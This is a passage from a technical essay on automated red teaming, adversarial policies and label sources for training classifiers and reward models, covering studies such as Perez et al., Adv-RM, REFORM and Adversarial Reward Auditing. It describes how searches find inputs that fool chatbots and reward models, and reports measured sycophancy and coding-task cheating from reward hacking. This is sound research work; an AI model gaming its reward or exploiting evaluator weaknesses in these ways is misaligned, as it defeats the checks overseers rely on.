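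With robots, every real trial takes time and can break something. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) first collected a limited set of robot trials with known outcomes, varying conditions such as lighting and object colour. They then trained a network to place the trials on a map, with those that ended the same way close together and those that ended differently far apart. A policy learned to move around this map towards failures. After each move, it received the outcome of the nearest real trial, so the search needed no further trials.

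The system was right about 81% of the time on average when picking which of two conditions was more likely to make the robot fail. The best vision-language model, which judged from pictures and text, was right 54% of the time. On 21 unseen changes, the search's accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%, depending on the task. The search also found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than the vision-language models did. But it relies on past outcomes, so if a patch of the map contains only successful trials, the policy will treat the whole patch as safe, even if the robot would fail somewhere inside it.

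*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used an image editor to alter what a robot's camera saw and an anomaly detector to predict how much the robot's success rate would fall, without using an adversarial policy. Over more than 500 real trials in twelve conditions, the predicted and actual success rates differed by just under 0.19 on average. The predictions are therefore too imprecise to certify a robot, but accurate enough to decide what to test first.

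### Why a trained search settles on one weakness

The best-known example of a search getting stuck comes from red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to judge whether the replies were offensive. Before reinforcement learning, the question writer drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 times across half a million questions. After reinforcement learning, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the policy had learned that asking what someone would do if they were invisible often drew offensive replies.

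One might blame this on too little exploration. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the objective. If a policy produces outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $a_i$ is the amount by which that outcome's reward exceeds the policy's current average, then training to maximise the average reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

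When two failures earn the same reward, $a_i = a_j$, but the ratio still grows in favour of whichever failure is already more common. The policy samples that failure more often, so training reinforces it more and makes it even more common.

Solving the equation for a small case shows how strong the effect is. Suppose 2% of the generator's outputs are falls through ice and 1% are stabbings. The classifier misses both, so they receive equal reward, and the remaining 97% of outputs receive none. The ratio of falls to stabbings starts at 2 to 1, rises to 6 to 1 by the time half of the policy's outputs are failures, and reaches about 16 to 1 when 90% are.

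The usual defence against this collapse is a penalty for drifting from the generator. Sinha and colleagues say only that the penalty opposes the collapse, which slightly understates its effect. If the generator produces one failure twice as often as another and both earn the same reward, the ideal policy under the penalty keeps that 2 to 1 ratio. But a light penalty magnifies small differences in reward. With the penalty's weight $\beta$ at 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies the ratio by $e^{0.05/0.01}$, or about 148. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, the heaviest penalty tested gave questions about as varied and about as effective as those written by paid human adversaries, while the lightest gave the questions about being invisible.

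More recently, Tava (2026) also found, in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, that a searcher can succeed more often while its outputs become less varied. Tava trained a searcher in three runs against a chatbot that was learning to resist it. After 24 updates, the spread of meanings among the searcher's outputs for any one task had fallen to 61% to 63% of its starting level, while its success rate had kept rising. In two of the runs the spread first rose well above its starting level, so a short test of those runs would have suggested that training increased variety.

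A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause of the fall in spread. When the chatbot was frozen, the spread fell sooner and ended about equally low, so the chatbot's resistance did not cause the fall. Halving the searcher's learning rate delayed the fall and made it smaller. From the first round, the successful outputs were more alike than the batch as a whole, and a reward for success alone reinforces those outputs. This explanation fits the equation, but it is tentative because each condition was run only once.

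### Rewards for variety

The obvious remedy is to reward the policy for trying something new. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a novelty bonus to the reward for success. RoboMD instead penalizes the policy more each time it repeats the same move. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward by the frequency of the outcome, so the reward per find is a fifth as large for a weakness that appears in half the outputs as for one that appears in a tenth. At equilibrium, the policy produces each outcome in proportion to its original reward. On a test grid with several equally good targets, ordinary training settled on one, while the corrected version covered them all.

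It is obvious when two outcomes are the same on a grid, but with text someone has to set a rule. The rule must settle, for example, whether a stabbing with a sword and a stabbing with a spear are one weakness or two, and the policy will exploit a careless one. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that searchers could satisfy rewards for variety by rewording a handful of strategies, after which their coverage of new ones stopped growing. Tava found the reverse problem in measurement, where a test for shared phrases showed almost no change while the spread of meanings roughly halved.

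Rewarding variety works better when it covers more than wording. *CoFiBreak* (2026) rewarded new strategies as well as new content and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest competing method. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a term that encouraged variety slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of test and raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, however, the term made training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

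A more systematic search records what it has already found. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, did this for robots controlled by models that take in images and instructions. They varied 25 numbers that set the object positions, the camera, the lighting and the colours. To tell whether two scenes were different, they took the model's internal activity when it was first shown each scene, reduced it to two numbers, and divided the resulting plane into a 100 by 100 grid.

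Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero and rises as the search finds scenes there that make the robot fail. The reward for a new scene is the amount by which its failure rate exceeds its cell's threshold. A scene that makes the robot fail three times out of four earns 0.75 in an empty cell but only 0.25 in a cell whose threshold has reached 0.5. A scene where all four attempts fail counts as zero, because the task may be impossible there. Across three robot models, this search found a more varied set of difficult scenes than random sampling or a search that rewarded failure alone.

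Training several policies from the same generator may do little to uncover different weaknesses. In Tava's reanalysis of the three original runs, which had different random seeds, the same broad family of outputs grew from 7% or 8% of the total to between 41% and 74%. The equation suggests that the weakness that comes to dominate is largely the one the generator exploited most often before training, which is the same for every copy. Separate policies are more likely to help if they start from different generators, or if each one loses reward for repeating what the earlier ones found.

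A reader of the Interconnects post, who had worked on adversarial objects for robots to grasp, doubted whether the hardest cases were the most useful for training and thought covering rare but realistic situations might matter more.

### From finds to a failure rate

If 5% of a policy's outputs are failures, that figure describes the policy. It would be 10% after more training, and the filter would be just as safe as before. To estimate how often the generator produces failures in ordinary use, a developer has to correct for the policy's preference for them. The standard method is importance weighting, in which each find counts in proportion to how likely ordinary sampling was to produce it:

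$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{G(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if output $i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the generator's probability of producing that output, and $\pi$ is the policy's. Both probabilities are easy to compute with language models. The formula assumes that the prompts $x_i$ come from ordinary use.

Suppose people label 1,000 of the policy's outputs and find 50 failures. Of these, 45 are falls through ice, which the policy writes 9,000 times as often as the generator does, so each has a weight of 1/9,000. The other five are stabbings, which it writes 1,000 times as often, so each has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is

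$$\hat P=\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{45}{9000}+\frac{5}{1000}\right)=\frac{0.005+0.005}{1000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

After weighting, the policy's 5% failure rate corresponds to one in 100,000 in ordinary use. The two weaknesses matter equally in ordinary use, although the search found one nine times as often as the other.

The method goes wrong when the policy rarely exploits one of the classifier's weaknesses. Suppose the generator also writes poisonings that the classifier misses, at a rate of two in 100,000 outputs, but the policy writes them only once in a million. The 1,000 labelled outputs will almost certainly include none, so the estimate will stay at one in 100,000 when the true rate is three in 100,000. If one does turn up, its weight of 20 will push the estimate to about 2%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns of the same problem in language models, where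 a search can make failures far more frequent and still leave the estimate useless because it covers some of them too thinly.

A common safeguard, which *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses for language models, is to mix in ordinary samples. If half the outputs come from the generator and the developer computes the weights for the mixture, no weight can exceed 2. One poisoning would then add at most 0.2 percentage points to the estimate instead of 2. But a sample of 1,000 outputs would still have only about a 1% chance of including a poisoning.

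This is why finding a failure takes far fewer episodes than measuring a failure rate. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues cut the number of episodes needed to find one fall by a factor of about 3,100. Estimating the rate of falls to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 without it, a reduction by a factor of only 34. For driving, the factor was 14. They take the estimator's steadiness as a sign that it sampled all the kinds of failure. Steadiness alone can't establish that, as the poisonings show, but they also ran a much better check by comparing the estimates with the true rates, which they got from 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car.

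A simulator supplies the outcome of every episode, but few developers will have anything like that for a text classifier. In the example above, people had to label all 1,000 outputs because nobody can compute the sum without knowing which 950 were harmless.

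## Where do the labels come from if no person gives them?

Labelling 1,000 outputs by hand to find 50 failures is slow, so several research groups have looked for ways to avoid it. They train an exploiting policy, collect its outputs and often retrain the classifier on them, without new human labels. The classifier's score can't show which outputs it got wrong, so the labels have to come from another source. Researchers have used the rules of a game, old labels carried over to slightly altered inputs, labels from a second model, and a blanket rule that everything the policy produces is bad. All of these can give wrong labels, and how often they do depends on the task.

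### Games and worked solutions

Labels are easiest to get in a competitive game, because the rules determine who won. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained exploiting policies against simulated humanoid robots that had already learned to play simple sports. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The exploiting policy controlled the blocker, and its only reward came at the end of each match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

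This blocker won 86% of its matches, against 47% for an ordinary one, after less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. It fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions, never standing up. The runner, which could sense where its opponent's joints were, usually failed to get past.

A lost match doesn't prove that the runner made a mistake, since it might have met a better opponent. So Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. With the position hidden, the runner lost 78% of matches against the ordinary blocker instead of 47%, but it won 99% against the exploiting policy, which had therefore been winning by confusing the runner rather than by stopping it. Blockers that moved at random or exerted no force won less than 1% of matches, so odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner. Further training protected the runner from this policy, but a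 new policy trained against the improved runner beat it by physically getting in its way.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Part of KataGo's neural network is a classifier that estimates the chance of winning from any position, and the result of each finished game labels every estimate it made during that game. The exploiting policy won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lost to most human amateurs, so it had found a weakness in KataGo without learning to play Go well.

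An earlier policy from the same project shows how a rule can settle a label that people would dispute. KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computers that treats every stone left on the board as alive. The policy left some hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The policy then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for the territory containing those stones. Two human players would normally agree that the stones were dead, remove them and give KataGo the area. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games when it played without searching ahead, but many Go players would say it had won them.

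Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained another policy against this defended version. The new policy lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. The corrected label made the finding much more convincing, because losing those stones is a blunder under any Go rules. The new policy also beat the undefended program in 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

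Mathematical solutions can be scored almost as games are. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and labelling those steps by hand is tedious. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes a way to train one without manual step labels. A generator rewrites correct steps and earns 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 for a step that is still correct.

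These points depend on whether the rewritten step is correct, which a program determines by comparing it with the original step in a worked solution. The program checks, among other things, whether the two steps are algebraically equivalent, whether they give the same numbers and whether the new one divides by zero. The worked solutions came with the training problems, so no one had to write new ones.

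The program considers only rewrites that stay close to the original, which makes its labels more reliable. A small edit that changes the result of a correct step nearly always makes the step wrong, whereas a very different step might be a valid alternative route. Even within this limit, the generator's errors became quite subtle. Early in training it miscounted the odd numbers on a die. Later it wrote a step with correct arithmetic but a wrong method, taking the plain average of 2/6 and 1/6 when one case was twice as likely as the other, and got 1/4 instead of 2/9. Problem solvers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate when guided by the finished reward model than when guided by the best earlier one.

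A story has neither a final score nor a worked solution, so the injury classifier would need some other source of labels.

### Small changes to labelled inputs

If a person has labelled a photograph as a cat and a program alters each pixel by an amount too small to see, the photograph still shows a cat. The old label covers every such alteration. An attack can therefore search through them for one that the classifier gets wrong, and nobody has to check that it is a failure. For an input $x$ with label $y$, the chance that a classifier $f$ is vulnerable to such an attack is

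$$P\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\big)$$

where the condition on $x'$ says that no pixel has changed by more than $\epsilon$. Researchers call this the robust error.

One label now covers infinitely many inputs, but learning to get all of them right can take far more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) shows this in a simple model with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, one centred at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$. A classifier can estimate $\mu$ by averaging its labelled points after reversing the sign of those from the second class. A single labelled point can be enough for good accuracy on ordinary inputs, but robust accuracy requires many more.

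Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restate the result for the case where ordinary accuracy takes $n_0$ labelled points. Robust accuracy then takes roughly

$$n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

points, and no learning method can do much better. Suppose 10 labels are enough for ordinary accuracy, the inputs have 10 million dimensions, and an attacker can shift each one by a fifth of the typical distance between a centre and zero. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives 400 points.

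The classifier needs the extra points to remove noise. An average of 10 points has a random error in each of its 10 million coordinates. An ordinary new input has its own random errors, and the two sets mostly cancel out. But an attacker can change every coordinate slightly in the direction that makes the classifier's error worse, and the effects of these millions of small changes add up.

Carmon and colleagues prove that in this model the extra points don't need human labels. They train a first classifier on the $n_0$ labelled points, use it to predict labels for a much larger unlabelled set, and average again using the predicted labels. The random errors shrink as the set grows. Wrong labels weaken the true signal but don't erase it, as long as correct labels clearly outnumber them. In the proof, 58% correct is enough.

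Experiments with real images gave similar results. The researchers started with 73,000 labelled photographs of house numbers and added 531,000 more with the labels removed. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 percentage points, and restoring the true labels added at most 1 more. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement gained from the same number of labelled images.

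The guessed labels come from the original classifier, so they add no information beyond what it had already learned. What's new is the real images and the assumption that small changes to an image don't change its correct label. Much of the benefit depends on that assumption. When Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to a standard labelled set and trained in the ordinary way, the classifier got 96% of unaltered test images right and none of the attacked ones. When training also penalised it for changing its answer under small alterations, it got 62.5% of the attacked images right.

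The method suits a classifier that handles ordinary inputs well and fails only when someone tampers with them, but Redwood's classifier also failed on some ordinary sentences. If a classifier accepts "I dropped my baby as I ran" and its own output is used as the label, the label will be "no injury". Training for stability would then teach it to accept light rewordings of the sentence too.

Text also has no good equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel, because a one-word edit can reverse the meaning, as when "dropped the baby" becomes "almost dropped the baby". In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) partly get around this by using pairs of answers that someone has already compared. They change characters or words in the rejected answer until it outscores the chosen one. They count this as a successful attack because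 they assume the edited answer is still the worse of the two.

The label surely still holds after an edit that only adds a typo or repeats a word. But the search could run for up to 512 steps, each time favouring edits that raised the score, and by the end little may remain of the answer the person rejected. The label will usually still be correct, because such heavy editing tends to produce garbage, which is worse than a decent answer. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) relies directly on gibberish being worse than a good answer. Its trained search finds gibberish that leading reward models score above good answers, although they give random gibberish low scores.

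Paraphrases would be more useful for the injury classifier, since a faithful paraphrase of a text that describes an injury still describes an injury. Tamber and colleagues had a language model paraphrase their training texts and trained the scoring models to give each text and its paraphrase similar scores. This improved robustness so little that they left it out of their final method. Paraphrasing also depends on the language model preserving the meaning, which is hardest to guarantee for the obscure sentences that cause the classifier to fail.

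### Adv-RM and the second opinion

Attacks that edit an existing answer stay near text that someone has judged. Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, wanted a policy that could write something quite new and still have a label for it. Their method, Adv-RM, takes the label from a second reward model. If $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second model, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns

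$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the prompt's threshold, which is the ordinary generator's average score. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers rescaled both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried $\lambda$ values of 8, 10 and 12.

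With $\lambda$ at 10, an answer above the threshold that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second gets a reward of 21. If it scores 1 on both, the reward is −9. Above the threshold, lowering the second score by a point adds ten times as much reward as raising the first by a point. The policy therefore learns to write answers that the second model scores very low and the first scores slightly higher than usual.

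The unequal weights matter because if $\lambda$ is 1, the policy can get a high reward for an answer that both models score highly, as long as one scores it much higher than the other. In a test with a large reward model as the judge, equal weights cut the success rate from 93% to 16%. Removing the threshold cut it to zero, presumably because the policy could then get a high reward for answers that both models scored very low.

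Adv-RM assumes that an answer is bad if it is unlike the generator's usual output and the second model gives it a low score. To check this, Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement between two small reward models with the large model's judgments of quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on the generator's ordinary answers, so disagreement explained about 0.25% of the variation in quality. On the adversarial policy's answers, the correlation was −0.70, and disagreement explained about half of the variation.

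They also attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to judge 50 pairs of answers for each method. The first three columns of numbers give the success rates by human judgement.

| Reward model attacked | Swapping in synonyms | Policy rewarded by score alone | Adv-RM | Adv-RM, judged by the language model Llama 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% |
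| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% | 82% |

These are large gains, and the failures were easy to recognise. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. But for two of the three models, people confirmed only about four-fifths of the automatic labels. If the same rate held for 1,000 pairs added to a training set, around 200 would have wrong or doubtful labels.

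The last column shows the risk of using another model as the judge. The attacks against Llama-Nemotron had a success rate of 83% when people judged them and 24% when Llama 405B did. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial answers fooled the judge as well as the reward model. A developer who relied on Llama 405B would have concluded that the reward model was fairly safe.

Adv-RM's assumption also suits its task, because there are far more ways to write a bad answer than a good one. When a strange answer gets a terrible score from the second model, the score is probably right. But most strange sentences don't contain an injury, so a policy that looks for sentences one injury classifier accepts and another rejects could easily find harmless sentences that the second classifier wrongly rejects. Adding those to the training data as injuries would make the filter reject more good text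 without catching any more injuries. The same formula could therefore work much less well for Redwood's problem, though nobody seems to have tried it.

After training the policy, the researchers keep only the answers that pass the threshold and on which the models disagree by about two standard deviations more than on ordinary answers. They pair each one with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and label the ordinary answer as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human preferences, retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the policy's answers.

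Training a reward model and then a language model against it took 224 hours of computing on A100 chips. Each of the two rounds of Adv-RM added about as much again, which tripled the total to 672 hours.

### Does the search beat an ensemble?

A developer with two reward models could also combine their scores and skip the search, as Shlegeris's no-free-lunch argument recommends. Bukharin and colleagues tried this by training language models against the average score of an ensemble, and against the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Adv-RM did at least as well as both methods, and usually better. Its main benefit was to delay reward hacking. Language models trained with it kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, although the best quality they reached was only a little higher.

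*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison. It measures sycophancy, defined here as giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. A version of Llama trained against an ordinary reward model did this 67.6% of the time. Training against an ensemble's average score reduced the rate to 49.8%, and Adv-RM reduced it to 47.6%. On a test of cheating in programming tasks, the rates were 56.9%, 40.6% and 36.4%. So the ensemble achieved 80% to 90% of Adv-RM's improvement without any search. Adv-RM's advantage was larger for helpfulness, where it scored 72.8 to the ensemble's 66.9.

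The search seems to help in practice, but these results don't show that it found anything a developer couldn't already have learned from the models. Neither comparison gave the ensemble the best available rule. The correlations suggest distrusting an answer only when the models' disagreement is extreme. Adv-RM applies such a rule when it picks its training pairs, while the ensembles either averaged the scores or penalised all disagreement. A fair comparison would have the ensemble use the same cut-off to reject answers directly. If Adv-RM still did better, the likely reason would be that its policy had reached answers that ordinary training data never covers, so the retrained model could learn from them.

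Both approaches fail when the two reward models make the same mistake. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss such failures, and the formula makes finding them less likely than it would be by chance. If both models overrate flattery, a flattering wrong answer earns a negative reward, such as the −9 in the example above, and training steers the policy away from it. A search rewarded by the first score alone might find it.

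How much this matters depends on how different the models are. In the simulated tests, the two small reward models were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the examples. Their disagreement can therefore reveal errors that depend on that order, but not a bias in the data. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on sycophancy to shared biases of this kind. A second model trained on other people's judgements would be a better source of labels.

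### Calling everything the policy produces a failure

A 2022 proposal for training AI systems, called an oversight league, goes further by using no second opinion. People supply a fixed set of good behaviours or outcomes at the start. An agent then tries to satisfy an evaluator, which learns to accept the human examples and reject whatever the agent does. As the agent improves, its outputs become harder to tell from the human examples, and the evaluator is supposed to improve with it. The proposal draws on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real photographs. VICE, a method for training robots, likewise treats the states a robot visits as failures.

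Here the label comes from the output's source. This works well at first, because nearly all of the agent's early outputs are bad. But when the agent succeeds, the evaluator still learns to count the success as a failure.

A little algebra shows how much damage this does. Suppose the evaluator trains on equal numbers of human examples and agent outputs. Let $p(z)$ be how often an outcome $z$ occurs among the examples and $q(z)$ how often it occurs among the agent's outputs. The most accurate evaluator then gives $z$ the score

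$$E(z)=\frac{p(z)}{p(z)+q(z)}$$

Suppose a robot has to put a book on a shelf, and its successes look exactly like the human examples. A success scores 1/1.01, or 0.99, when the robot succeeds 1% of the time, 0.67 when it succeeds half the time, and 0.5 when it always succeeds. Failures score 0, so the evaluator ranks successes above failures even though many of its training labels are wrong.

The result is worse when a success looks different from the examples. Suppose every example shows the book standing upright, but the robot lays it flat on the shelf, which the user would also have been happy with. No example looks like this, so $p$ and the score are both 0, however rarely the robot does it. The evaluator has learned to reject a good outcome, so the agent learns to avoid it.

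For text, the labels can be wrong from the start. Only about 8% of attempts in Bukharin and colleagues' basic attack exposed a real failure, so labelling all of the attack policy's answers bad would have mislabelled most of the rest.

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi raised a more general objection to oversight leagues. Many different evaluators fit the same starting examples, and he saw no argument that the process would settle on one that people wanted. In the bookshelf case, one evaluator might accept any book on the shelf, and another only upright books. If all the pictures were taken in the daytime, a third might accept only upright books in daylight. The agent's outputs can't determine which evaluator is right, because they all count as bad. They can help correct an evaluator that accepts too much, but not one that accepts too little.

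In reply, the proposer agreed that pressure from the agent might not be enough to make the evaluator match human preferences accurately. Generative adversarial networks provide some evidence for the idea, since their images are much closer to real photographs than to noise, but the images still contain visible flaws. The proposer also considered letting the evaluator ask people for more good examples. That would answer much of Shimi's objection, but it would bring back the human labels that the scheme was meant to avoid.

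### More careful ways to label by authorship

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also label an answer according to which model wrote it, but they choose the author to fit the label. To get bad answers, they train a language model on human preferences with every choice reversed, so that it favours whatever people rejected. Their method, REFORM, then steers this model towards high scores one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it takes the five tokens that the reversed model considers most likely and picks the one that maximises

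$$R(x,y_{<i}\,v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $v$ the candidate token, $R$ the reward model's score and $\pi^-$ the reversed model's probability. The second term, with weight $\alpha$, keeps the text readable. To find good answers that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts from a normally trained model and steers towards low scores instead.

The labels come from the original human preferences, which the two language models extend to new text. They stay correct only if steering doesn't change whether an answer is good or bad. The reward model is right more often than not, so a bad answer may get a high score by becoming better. For example, a harmful answer might turn into a polite refusal, which would then enter the training data labeled as harmful. Restricting the choice to five likely tokens limits this risk. With ten or more, the search found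 more failures among bad answers, but the text became less readable.

Pathmanathan and Huang had two other language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, check whether the generated answers still belonged to the intended class. They also say that another round of human labeling could improve the training data. One of their examples, in which a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, suggests that the existing data needs relabeling too. The reward model gave −1.2 to a refusal in garbled English with random capitals and 2.1 to an answer that described an attack. This is a clear failure if the model is supposed to reward harmlessness. But the answer marked as preferred in the dataset, which scored 3.3, also described an attack, so in this case the reward model had learned from its labels to score such answers highly.

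Training on the new examples made the reward model more resistant on average to changes such as padding, repetition and misspelling. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Wrong labels among the new examples could explain the drop, but the experiment can't separate that from other causes.

Beigi and colleagues deal with the mislabelled successes more directly. In their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, a policy called the Hacker is trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activity as input instead of the text. It is trained on good examples that people preferred and that were checked against a measure of task success. Only some of the Hacker's outputs are used as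 bad examples, because some high-scoring outputs deserve their scores.

To choose among them, they compare each output with a pair of answers that people have already ranked. Let $G$ be the amount by which the output's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Let $C$ be the cosine of the angle between two directions in the reward model's internal activity, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's output. The suspicion score is

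$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's output 4, so $G$ is 2. The suspicion score is 0 if the output differs from the rejected answer in the same way as the preferred one does ($C = 1$), and 2 if it differs in an unrelated way ($C = 0$). An output therefore becomes a bad example only if it scores higher than the answer people preferred and seems to have gained its score in a different way.

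The researchers also tried other ways of choosing the bad examples, which shows how much careful labeling helps. They measured AUC, the probability that the Auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit (0.5 is no better than guessing). The AUC was 0.74 when they treated all of the Hacker's outputs as bad, 0.80 when a measure of task success confirmed the bad examples, and 0.82 when they used the suspicion score. They then used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspected exploits. Sycophancy was 40.3% and cheating on programming tasks was 27.9% when all of the Hacker's outputs were labeled bad, compared with 36.4% and 18.4% when the suspicion score was used.

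Labeling everything as bad worked tolerably here, and a filter built from old human preferences recovered the rest of the benefit without new labels. The filter may have beaten the confirmed labels because it selects harder examples, but the 0.02 gap is too small to support a firm conclusion.

The filter inherits the faults of those preferences. Beigi and colleagues say that it can miss exploits that lie along the preferred direction, as well as problems in the preference data. If the people who ranked the original answers tended to choose the flattering one, a more flattering answer lies in the direction they preferred, so its suspicion score will be close to zero however high the reward model scores it. To correct that, someone would have to look at flattering answers again and judge them differently.

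## Which examples are worth a human label?

Old preference data can't be used to correct its own errors, so people have to label some examples, and a selection rule determines which ones. The common rules are short formulas that define a useful label differently. On some problems, none of them does much better than choosing examples at random.

### Four selection rules

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an injury that the classifier gives to a snippet $x$. Uncertainty sampling picks the snippet whose score is closest to even odds:

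$$\arg\min_x \left|\,p(x)-\tfrac12\,\right|$$

Choosing the snippets that the classifier scores closest to 50% takes a single model and almost no extra computation. But a score of 50% can have two causes. The classifier may not have learned enough to judge the snippet (epistemic uncertainty), or people may disagree about the answer (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

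Ensemble disagreement is an attempt to separate the two. The developer trains $M$ classifiers for the same task and picks the snippet on which their scores vary most:

$$\arg\max_x \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(x)-\bar p(x)\big)^2$$

where $\bar p(x)$ is their average score. If two classifiers both give a snippet 50%, the variance is zero and the rule passes over it. If one gives 1% and the other 99%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.24, and the rule picks the snippet because at least one of the classifiers is badly wrong about it.

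A distance rule ignores the scores and picks whatever is least like the examples in the labelled set $L$:

$$\arg\max_x \min_{\ell\in L}\big\|\phi(x)-\phi(\ell)\big\|$$

Here $\phi$ turns a snippet into a list of numbers, usually taken from a model's internal activity. The rule can find kinds of text that nobody has labelled, but it can also fill the queue with gibberish.

The threshold rule looks only at snippets that the filter accepts and picks the ones that barely got through:

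$$\arg\max_{x\,:\,p(x)<\tau}\ p(x)$$

Sanjoy Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes two aims for a selection rule. One is to shrink the set of classifiers still consistent with the labels, as uncertainty sampling and ensemble disagreement do. The other is to use natural clusters in the unlabelled data, which is closer to what the distance rule does. The threshold rule has the narrower purpose of finding mistakes that a working filter would let through. Learners that act in an environment need other rules. Singh and colleagues asked users about the states their classifier scored highest, and ReQueST has four rules of its own.

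### Placing a cut-off on a line

In the standard example in favour of active learning, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and every input above some unknown cut-off is bad. The goal is to place the cut-off to within 0.001.

Finding the cut-off to within about 0.001 takes about 1,000 random labels. The gap between labeled points that contains the cut-off is then about 0.002 wide on average, and the midpoint of a gap that wide is off by at most 0.001. A learner that chooses which points to label starts with 0.5. If 0.5 is bad, the cut-off lies below it, and the learner labels 0.25 next. Each label halves the remaining interval, so after 10 labels it is $1/2^{10}$, or 1/1,024, wide.

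Random labels do badly because most of them soon become redundant. After 100 random labels, the gap is about 0.02 wide, so 98% of further ones fall outside it and add no information. A question that halves the gap has two equally likely answers, so it always yields a full bit. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the general rule that $\log_2 m+1$ chosen labels do as well as $m$ random ones.

Uncertainty sampling leads to binary search, since a reasonable classifier's confidence is lowest midway between neighbouring examples with different labels. At least one rule that starts by spreading its labels widely also leads to binary search. The learner in *MaxiMin Active Learning in Overparameterized Model Classes* (2019) labels the midpoint of the largest gap until two neighbouring labels differ, then keeps halving the space between them.

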